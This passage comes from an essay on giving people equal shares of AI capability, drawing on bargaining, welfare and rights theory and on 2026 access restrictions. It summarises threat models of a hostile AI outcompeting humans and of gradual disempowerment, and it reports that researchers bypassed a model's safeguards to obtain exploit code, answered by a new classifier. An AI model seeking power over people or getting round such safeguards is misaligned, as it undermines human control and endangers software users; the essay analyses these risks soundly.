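The simplest remedy for unequal agents is to give everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its markets. No participant could then lose money because a colleague had a better one. But two copies of a model don't necessarily divide the gains equally. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer got only 37.9 percent of the gains. With a model like that, someone who mostly sells would do better than someone who mostly buys. A common model also wouldn't remove differences in instructions, savings and evidence.

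People with money could still pay for a stronger model. A government could forbid this, but it would then be telling people which model to spend their shares on, and the freedom to choose is much of the reason for having shares.

Improving the weakest agents would restrict people less than limiting what they can buy. *PieArena* (2026) tested models on negotiation exercises from a business school, and GPT-5 matched or beat trained students. Adding a structure to guide the models' bargaining helped weak and middling models a great deal and the best ones very little. If that held outside the exercises, a free agent could perform nearly as well as a paid one.

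### Training people to use their shares

Malta requires people to take a course before they get a subscription, which makes sense if the benefit depends on skill. There is still little evidence that short training closes the gap. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. These beginners scored 45 percent, against 38 percent for beginners who used ChatGPT without a roadmap, and the roadmap seemed to help those with the least AI skill most. Both findings were only weakly significant. Anand and Idan also recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, which their experiment did not test.

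The teachers in Sierra Leone had five to six hours of training and led every lesson, yet the stronger students still gained most. In Kenya, both groups of owners received only brief instruction at the start. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people choose among an AI's suggestions. He estimated that the AI adviser cost a few dollars per person. Coaches would cost much more, so a government might have to choose between giving everyone more computing time and giving some people a coach.

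### Larger shares for people who can do less with them

Sen's argument suggests a more direct remedy, which is to give more hours to people who get less out of each one. Suppose Ana finishes three tasks an hour with her agent and Ben finishes one. With 100 hours each, she finishes 300 tasks and he finishes 100. To make their results equal, Ana would get 50 hours and Ben 150:

Ana: 50 × 3 = 150 tasks

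Ben: 150 × 1 = 150 tasks

Their shares are no longer equal, and together they finish 300 tasks instead of 400. The loss grows quickly as the difference in their speeds increases. If Ana finished 99 tasks an hour, equal results would require giving Ben 198 of the 200 hours. Each would then finish 198 tasks, and the total would fall from 10,000 to 396.

More hours may not help people whose difficulty has another cause. Anand and Idan required some beginners to study with ChatGPT for four hours a day instead of three, but those beginners scored 37 percent, no better than the others. The weaker Kenyan owners might have lost more with more advice. Extra computing time helps people who are short of it, such as a blind person whose agent has to describe every image on a page, or someone with a long illness who has to deal with several insurers.

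Deciding who qualifies for extra hours would also be hard. Ben may be slow with letters and quick with music, so the size of his disadvantage depends on what he wants to do. If slow users got more hours, everyone would have a reason to look slow. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised a different objection in her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?*, arguing that a state that compensates people for lacking talent has to tell them officially that they are inferior.

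Sen proposed equality in basic abilities, such as moving about, getting enough food and taking part in the life of the community. Neither he nor Dworkin asked for equal results in everything. For AI, Sen's proposal might mean giving people enough extra hours that everyone can apply for a benefit or understand a diagnosis, but not enough to make everyone an equally good negotiator.

Dworkin extended his insurance remedy to disability. Suppose one person in ten will need far more computing time than the rest, and nobody knows who. If ten people with 100 hours each agree to put 10 into a fund, that person can receive the fund's 100 hours and end up with 190, while everyone else has 90. The other nine lose no more than the 10 hours they put in, however little the tenth person can do with the extra time. The scheme also avoids ranking everyone by talent, because its administrators only have to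 check for the conditions it covers.

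## Individuals' shares against firms, governments and suppliers

Giving individuals equal shares of AI capability doesn't determine how they will fare against a company or a government. A tenant's landlord, for example, may be a company with thousands of flats and far more computing time than the tenant has. Individuals also remain dependent on whoever supplies the AI.

### Copying the best strategy

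On an optimistic view, people can keep their influence over the future as long as they keep their resources. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined the assumption behind this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, the groups and the AI should all end up with equal influence, leaving people with 99 percent of the total.

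The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra mark never hurts.

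The reasoning also works with a company in place of the AI. If a company has 1,000 hours of computing time and ten people have 100 hours each, the ten together should be able to keep half of the influence. But the argument only supports the claim that people can keep the share they start with. Under Altman's imagined split, personal shares would account for at most 40 percent of the influence.

The argument about copying strategies also applies to groups rather than individuals. One person with 100 hours can't copy a strategy that needs 1,000, let alone train a leading model. Individuals would have to pool their shares to copy what the largest companies do.

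Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. People may be unable to build AI that serves them as well as a hostile AI serves itself. They are physically fragile, so an opponent that doesn't need food or clean air could outlast them in a war. An opponent might talk them out of their aims, or win concessions because it fears disaster less than they do. Companies have milder versions of some of these advantages. A company doesn't fall ill during a lawsuit, and it can wait longer than a tenant who needs the deposit back.

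People also care about much besides long-run influence. Suppose individuals own 40 percent of the world's computing capacity and companies own 60 percent, and capacity grows by 20 percent a year if its owners reinvest everything it earns. Companies do so. Individuals spend half their earnings on rent and entertainment, so their capacity grows by 10 percent a year. After ten years:

Individuals: 40 × 1.1¹⁰ = 104

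Companies: 60 × 1.2¹⁰ = 372

Individuals' share has fallen from 40 percent to about 22 percent, although nobody took anything from them. Christiano thought that caring less about the future would make people lose influence once, without changing the basic logic. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied in the comments on his post that even one such loss could be very large. He also doubted that people could copy strategies too complex for them to understand. He argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that is free to ignore them.

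Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, they could tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. This makes the AI's loyalty crucial, since a user who can't follow the strategy can't easily check whom it benefits.

A law could prevent the decline from 40 to 22 percent by reserving 40 percent of capacity for individuals every year, however much the companies built. Individuals would then depend on whoever enforced the law.

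### Everyone's representative, and the companies' too

In a January 2025 paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Companies and states have had to look after people partly because they needed them as workers, and that reason disappears if AI does the work. People could lose their influence this way without any AI trying to seize power.

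Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving each person a loyal AI representative would not be enough to stop people from gradually losing power. For illustration, he supposes that individuals now have 60 percent of the world's power to act, companies 20 and states 20. If only individuals got AI representatives, companies and states would lose ground. Kulveit thinks it would be strange to expect AIs loyal to individuals but none loyal to the AI companies or the US government. He expects everyone, including companies and states, to have them, perhaps with a minimum for every citizen and far more powerful ones for anybody who spends more on computing.

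Large companies can already afford better lawyers than their customers can, but Kulveit thinks better AI would give them a much larger advantage. At present both sides rely on human brains, and a company's thinking is sometimes no better than that of the best person working on the problem, so a customer can outsmart it. Kulveit expects that a cheap personal model would lose to a company's best model running with as much computing time as it could use.

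He also thinks companies have more to gain from the change than individuals do. A human brain is good at running one person's life but poor at running a corporation. A corporation has to spread its thinking across many employees, so information gets lost and decisions are slow. AI could remove much of that handicap.

Kulveit admits that the effect of unequal computing power on bargaining is unclear and needs a proper theory. His research group tried to study it by having AIs negotiate with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. In Project Deal, the closest evidence so far, the stronger model gained only a few dollars on each item, but neither side had a thousand times as much computing time as the other.

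Kulveit's last step works even if companies' agents are only as good as yours, because a company could have many of them working towards one goal and sharing what they learn. Suppose a landlord wants to raise the rent of 1,000 tenants by $20 a month. The landlord would gain $240,000 a year, so it would be worth spending a large part of that to win. Each tenant would lose $240 a year, so none of them could sensibly spend more than that alone. The tenants' agents could form a coalition, but they would first have to agree on what to ask for and who should pay, whereas the landlord's agents would already have their instructions.

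This is an argument against relying on personal agents alone. Kulveit hopes they will help "on the margin" and prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states have capable representatives. The 2025 paper also recommended developing AI delegates for people. But he thinks individuals also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Equal shares wouldn't produce such a state by themselves, and the usual way for citizens to control a state is to vote.

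### Loyal AIs and people's own assets

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the paper's argument in online discussions. He argued that if people have AIs loyal to them and keep control of their assets, they will use both to protect their power. Shareholders and board members, for example, will vote against arrangements that would take away their control of their companies. Even people without a personal representative could ask an AI for advice, and a loyal one would warn them. AIs could make nearly all the decisions, he argued, and it wouldn't matter so long as people still decided how to spend the profits.

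A critic replied with an example of two competing groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The critic expected the first group to win because it had fewer constraints, but also expected its human members to lose control.

Greenblatt's answer was that staying in charge needn't cost much. He imagined two AI companies, one of which cares about keeping humans in control. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. If the careful company can make its AI loyal at no extra cost, it can pursue power just as effectively as its rival and has nearly a 50 percent chance of winning. If it has to spend a month on making the AI loyal, and this works half the time, it must start more than a month ahead:

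(3 − 1) ÷ 6 × ½ = 1/6

Its chance has fallen to a third of what it was, but Greenblatt counts this as a one-time loss. The critic expected the loss to recur, because checking whether each new AI was trustworthy would remain expensive and less careful competitors would skip the checks. Recurring losses compound, so a company that loses 5 percent of its strength relative to rivals every year has only 36 percent of it left after 20 years.

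Even if Greenblatt is right, it doesn't follow that people would have equal influence. He expects "some humans" to keep most of the power, and wrote that this shouldn't reassure a typical person. Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He doesn't see why people who own capital would lose everything when wages disappear, since loyal AIs could invest for them. But he notes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he finds the gradual disempowerment paper most convincing as an account of how power could become concentrated among them.

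To include everyone, Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give each person some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new payment every year. Kulveit replied that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so citizens would rely on it even more than they do now. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but governments today also need their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to respect citizens' property, and they might later lose that reason.

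Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees real control. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval forerunners collected money that the king could spend, but today it collects taxes in his name and he has almost no say in them. Another commenter objected that British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. On that reading, the example fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

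Several kinds of evidence could help decide between Kulveit's and Greenblatt's views. Experimenters could give one side of a negotiation 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as much computing time as the other. If the advantage stopped growing early, a modest personal agent would protect its user nearly as well as an expensive one. Economists could compare companies that require human approval for major decisions with those that don't, to see whether the first group falls behind once or falls further behind every year. It would also help to know whether shareholders of highly automated companies can still reverse a decision they dislike. One of the paper's co-authors named a different test, whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, but said he wasn't certain of the answer.

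### What a supplier controls

Greenblatt's argument requires people to have assets as well as loyal AIs. A monthly allotment of tokens gives its holder no chips and no stake in a company. The supplier keeps those, and it decides which model the tokens will buy, what the model refuses to do, what it costs and how long it remains available. Governments can overrule the supplier on some of these points. Events in 2026 showed how quickly access can change:

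| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners of Anthropic, about 50 at first |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | The US government approves its return to a set of US organisations |
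| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The general public again |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6 | The US government reportedly clears it for wide release |

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether or not they were in the United States. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model that had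 been available for three days.

The government's concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back, but if its account is right, the order removed a model that millions of people used for other purposes without taking away the ability that worried the government.

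Fable 5 came back on different terms. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Fable users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

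Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of June, so someone with a fixed number of tokens for it would have kept the tokens but had no way to use them during that time. The loss would have been smaller if the tokens also worked with other models, because Anthropic's older ones stayed available. The terms of a share therefore matter as much as its size. A promise of a million tokens guarantees little if its terms let the supplier substitute a much weaker model.

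Everyone lost access equally in this case, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. If it could have, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 while the other roughly 95 percent of the world's people could not. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first. Any plan to give equal shares to everyone on Earth would face the same risk of unequal access as long as the best models came from one or two countries.

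The order's legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export rules apply to access to a model that stays on its owner's computers. Users receive only the model's outputs, and the Commerce Department has said that access to outputs that don't exist yet doesn't count as a release. A court might eventually agree with the essay, but the order took effect immediately. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

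### Models that most people can't use

Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so money alone couldn't buy access. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to repair them. On Amazon's cloud, only organisations on an initial allow-list could use the model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

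There is a good case for this inequality. If one person in a million wanted to attack a hospital's computers, giving everyone in the world an equal share of Mythos would arm 8,000 attackers. Restricting the model also helped people who couldn't use it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Fixing such flaws in a browser makes it safer for everyone who uses it.

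The restriction is harder to defend the longer it lasts. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to Mythos 5.1, a later version, remained limited to "a small set of vetted organizations". OpenAI's proposed right to AI doesn't promise people the most powerful models either. If the strongest models always go to selected organisations first, individuals will always have to use weaker ones when they bargain, however equally they divide the models they can get.

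Governments may also influence who gets access first. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and shared the names of its chosen partners with officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, presents this as a hypothetical. But outsiders would struggle to rule it out, because the government hasn't published its rules. As late as October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules cover.

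The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Such a law would let people find out why the government had taken a model away and challenge the decision, but it wouldn't give them a share of AI capability or stop a supplier from withdrawing a model for its own reasons.

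### Models and machines out of a supplier's reach

Models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.6, are called open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. They can't raise its price or recall the copies, and people with enough skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests. While Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone already running an open model could have kept using it.

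Governments also find published models harder to restrict. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the US government little legal room to do so. Courts may even treat a model's weights as constitutionally protected speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unsettled. But Khawam thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. A published model is also useless without a computer to run it. Someone who rents that computer depends on a data centre instead of a model supplier, although it is usually easier to find a new data centre than a new model of the same quality.

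People's access to AI is safest when they also own the computer it runs on, because no company or government can then easily switch it off from outside. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, on his laptop in November. Stored as compactly as those of Kimi K2.6, the model's 27 billion numbers take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

People who choose this independence get less capable AI. A model of that size is much weaker than the best ones, and a personal computer serving one person is less efficient than hardware serving hundreds at once. Companies can download the same open models and run them on thousands of chips, so publication doesn't reduce their advantage over individuals. It does give people a fallback, which is most valuable when a supplier has cut them off. Developers can also stop publishing new models, and the old ones would gradually fall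 behind.

Public provision would protect people against a company that raises its prices or loses interest. A public supplier could promise to keep a model available for several years, whereas Malta's subscriptions last only one. But in June 2026 the government forced the withdrawal by sending a company a letter, and if it had also owned the data centres, it could have acted directly. Citizens would therefore need an independent body to run the service, or a second supplier outside the government's control. A share that works with several suppliers, at least one of them in another country, would be harder to cut off than one tied to a single owner.

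### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. Restrictions that infringe the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

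Montana's right-to-compute law makes the government justify restrictions on computing. If a Montana town banned people from running AI on computers at home, it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, an advocacy group's case for a similar bill, contrasts this with making citizens persuade officials that a technology is lawful.

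An equal share would require somebody to provide computing time, and the right in the Montana law doesn't put that duty on anyone. A person who owns no computer has the same legal freedom as a company with a data centre, but only the company has hardware to use that freedom on. Freedom of the press is similar, since it stops the government from closing a newspaper but doesn't give every citizen a printing press.

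The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in Montana, because the June order came from Washington. The act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and doesn't override federal law. It also doesn't restrict private suppliers, so Anthropic could withdraw a model from Montana for commercial reasons without infringing anyone's right to compute.

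Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, calls the law half-baked because it creates no oversight body and sets no penalties. These gaps matter less for a right against government than for a duty on companies, since people can ask a court to strike down an unlawful restriction. But an individual is less likely than a data-centre company to have enough time and money for a lawsuit.

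Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The Ohio Legislature's similar bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, was in a House committee in March 2026.

Right-to-compute laws could make equal shares harder to protect. If Montana capped how many shares one buyer could hold, a company could challenge the cap under the state's Right to Compute Act because it would restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources. The state would then have to prove that the cap served an interest "of the highest order" and that no milder rule would achieve the same purpose.

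## What separate choices cannot settle

Giving everyone an equal share of AI capability changes who decides how to use it, but those decisions can still harm or benefit people who had no say in them. Economists call these effects externalities. For example, if someone spends 100 hours finding a dangerous fault in a model that everyone uses, the result is a public good, because it makes all the model's users safer, including those who contributed nothing.

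### Public goods

The ten people with 100 hours each could give some of their time to a common project, such as testing the model they all use. Suppose each hour given returns 0.3 of an hour's value to each of the ten, including the giver. Each hour given then creates three hours of value in total, so the project is well worth doing.

Nobody gives: 100 each

All ten give everything: 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 each

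Nine give everything and one keeps 100 hours: 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 370 for the one, and 270 for each of the nine

What a person should do seems to depend on how generous the others are, but it doesn't:

| Hours the other nine give | Result of keeping 100 hours | Result of giving 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 450 | 235 | 165 |
| 900 | 370 | 300 |

A person is always 70 hours better off keeping their 100 hours, because giving them returns only 30. The remaining 270 hours of value go to the other nine people. If each person cares only about their own total, all ten keep their hours and end up with 100 each instead of 300.

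The problem arises whenever an hour of work returns between 0.1 and 1 hour to each of the ten people. Below 0.1 the project wastes time, and above 1 people would give without prompting. The range widens as the group grows. If an hour of safety testing returned a millionth of an hour to each of eight billion people, it would create 8,000 hours of value, but the tester would get back only 3.6 milliseconds.

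Real people are more generous than this reasoning predicts, at least at first. In laboratory versions of the game, players typically give 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first round, and less as the rounds go on. The economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found one reason in a small 2001 experiment, in which about half the players gave more when others gave more, while nearly a third gave nothing regardless. The willing players presumably cut back once they notice that others aren't giving. Ten neighbours might be able to keep one another contributing, but it is much harder to see how eight billion strangers could.

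A vote would solve the problem in the ten-person example. All ten would support a rule requiring everyone to give 100 hours, because each would get 300 instead of 100. But if three of the ten got nothing from the project, the same rule would take all their hours and give them nothing back, and the other seven could still pass it. Matching funds, which add public money to what individuals choose to give, are meant to avoid both results.

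### Contests

In a contest, each person's effort harms the others by lowering their chances. In a standard model that Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, published in 1980, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Suppose Ana and Ben both claim the same 100 hours of computing time, and their effort is the time they spend arguing for it. If neither argues and they toss a coin, each can expect 50 hours. But if Ben doesn't argue, Ana can win for certain by arguing for a single hour.

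They settle at 25 hours each. Given that Ben spends 25, these are Ana's prospects:

Spending 10: 100 × 10/35 − 10 = 18.6

Spending 25: 100 × 25/50 − 25 = 25

Spending 50: 100 × 50/75 − 50 = 16.7

Ana and Ben each still have an even chance of winning, but together they have used up half the value of the prize. With ten claimants, each would spend 9 hours, for a total of 90 hours spent competing for 100. Cheaper AI wouldn't reduce this waste. If the prize were $100, Ana and Ben would each spend $25, however many hours that bought.

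Job applications have started to look like this. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Applicants as a group gain nothing from the increase unless employers hire more people or choose better.

Employers may choose worse when every applicant can produce a good letter. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute observed that some transaction costs are useful, because people who take the trouble to overcome them reveal something about their abilities or wishes. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert tested this idea with data from Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Before language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored an application to the job, but afterwards they weren't. The researchers then simulated a market in which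 employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The contest for jobs can therefore leave some people worse off than when they started, namely those whose letters used to set them apart.

Scientific publishing shows a similar pattern. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on one preprint server, and over 50% more on two others. Sophisticated writing had been a sign of a good paper, but in papers that AI had probably helped to write, it was associated with a lower chance of publication.

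AI can also help the people who judge a contest learn more about each contestant, so the extra effort brings them some benefit. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. An AI voice agent interviewed some of them in place of a human recruiter, but human recruiters made all the final decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of the applicants were still in the job after a month.

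Competition for the best deal may speed up bargaining between agents in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues also offer a more favorable interpretation, in which the extra computing goes into finding out what people want and building agreement. That is plausible when two agents look for a trade that suits both users, as Ana and Ben did with urgent and overnight hours, but less so when they are fighting over a fixed sum.

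Speed can also harm people outside the negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have turned a fall in share prices into a sudden collapse. They warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread into the human economy.

Equal shares limit how far a contest can escalate, because people who can't buy extra hours can't use more than they have. Any further limit needs a rule that binds all the contestants. That rule doesn't always need a public vote, because many contests have somebody in charge who can set it. Courts restrict the length of written arguments, and an employer can refuse to read more than one page.

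### Conflicting spheres of choice

Amartya Sen showed that things can go wrong even if people settle public matters together and private ones alone, as a liberal might suggest. Sen (1970) began with decisions as small as whether to sleep on your back or your belly, which he thought society should leave to you even if most of your neighbours care which you choose. He then proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever people prefer. It must rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. And it must give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

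His example has two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
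| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, and he would rather nobody did, so "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it". Together these put "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it". So if each decides for himself, Lewd reads the book, even though Prude could have read it instead and both would have preferred that.

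The conflict can arise even when the two people decide between different pairs of outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z. One person decides between X and Y and ranks the four in the order W, X, Y, Z. The other decides between Z and W and ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X, the first person picks X over Y, both prefer Y to Z, and the second picks Z over W. The combined ranking is circular, so every outcome has another ranked above it.

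Suppose Ana spends her evenings with an AI companion and Ben uses his agent to gamble. Each values their own habit at 1 and would value the other's giving up at 2. Each gets 1 if both carry on and would get 2 if both stopped, but each gains 1 by carrying on, whatever the other does. This has the same structure as the choice about giving hours, except that the "harm" here is only disapproval. If disapproval counted as harm, neighbours would have a claim over almost everything a person did with a share. That is a good reason to accept that both carry on, even though both would prefer that both stopped.

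The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen had misdescribed rights as a power to decide how society ranks two outcomes. Nozick thought a right lets its holder fix some feature of the world. If I may live in New York or Massachusetts and I choose Massachusetts, outcomes in which I live in New York are no longer available, and society chooses among the rest. No contradiction arises, because rights don't affect how society ranks outcomes.

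This is a better description of an equal share, whose holder decides how to use 100 hours without asking society to rank projects. But it doesn't give Prude and Lewd a result they like better. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, note that economists who developed Nozick's idea didn't claim that it removed the conflict, and that later work found several versions of the conflict under his kind of rights too. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepted that liberty includes being in charge of a choice, whatever the result. He insisted that it also includes getting what one would choose in one's private life, and that a society has to decide how much weight to give that when it conflicts with what everyone prefers.

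Allan Gibbard, another philosopher, proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. In his example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who is willing. Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If Edwin insists on his right to stay single, Angelina will use hers to marry the judge, the result he likes least. Gibbard's rule therefore treats his right as waived, and Edwin marries Angelina. Both prefer this to Angelina marrying the judge.

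Karni (1976) showed in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that the rule rewards bluffing. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she admits it, Edwin keeps his right and they stay single. If she pretends to want the judge, Edwin waives his right and she marries Edwin, as she wanted. Edwin can bluff back by pretending that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. If neither gives way, she marries the judge, which is the worst result for both. Karni doubted that people would regard a result as just if it rested on threats and cheating. The same bluff worked for Ana's agent in the market for hours.

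Prude and Lewd could instead sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, sees nothing illiberal in this contract, even if it is silly. One of his readers objected that the state would have to enforce it by punishing Lewd if he later read the book. Another reader answered that no liberal state would enforce such a contract, and that the two could have an informal understanding as friends. But once Prude has finished the book, Lewd has every reason to break that understanding.

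Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's choices. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) calls it utopian to try to persuade people not to care about others' choices, since many social problems exist because some people object to what others do.

Equal shares face a more practical difficulty, because somebody has to decide which matters are private. Gotoh and colleagues compare the colour of a shirt with smoking in a shared room. Each person can choose their own shirt. In the shared room, society must give either smokers the right to smoke or everyone else the right to clean air, and neither side can claim the decision as its own. An AI agent that records everything said in an office raises the same question. Ana may call it a use of her own hours, while Ben may say that his conversation isn't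 hers to record. They can't use their shares to settle this, because they disagree about what a share entitles its holder to do.

### Decisions with one answer for all

Ten people can put 600 hours into medicine and 400 into teaching, but they can't divide up whether a dangerous new system exists, because the outcome is the same for all of them. If nine companies develop AI slowly and the tenth develops it fast, everyone gets the tenth company's system as soon as that company builds it.

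Separate decisions are especially risky here because a single mistake is enough. Suppose ten companies could each build a system that would in fact do more harm than good. Each company studies the matter independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead:

Chance that at least one goes ahead: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

Chance that at least six of the ten are wrong: about 0.015 percent

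Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Nobody in the example is malicious or careless. Real companies read the same research and share many of the same incentives, so their mistakes would overlap and a majority vote would protect people less than these figures suggest. A vote could also block a beneficial system.

Rules about what a model must refuse have a similar weakness. If every model but one refuses to help design a virus, anyone who wants the virus will use that one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the same problem on an island where each landowner maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone's land floods. The argument covers only refusals that protect other people, so each person can still decide whether their model swears, gives blunt medical advice or takes sides in religious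 arguments.

Tomašev and colleagues give a less dramatic example. How easily a crash among AI agents could spread into the human economy depends on how closely the agents are connected to that economy. Many people's choices shape this connection, but no single person or company controls it. Someone whose own agent stays out of risky markets could still lose their job in the crash.

### One holder in millions

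Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes an extreme case of the problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists couldn't have known that beforehand. Bostrom thinks cities could not have survived if people had been able to make a nuclear weapon by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, because a few people among millions would always do it.

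His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals from acting and at making countries cooperate. He doesn't claim to have proved it. The arithmetic explains why equal shares are relevant. Suppose one person in 100 million would use a share to try to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success in a given year. That is 80 people worldwide:

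1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55 percent a year

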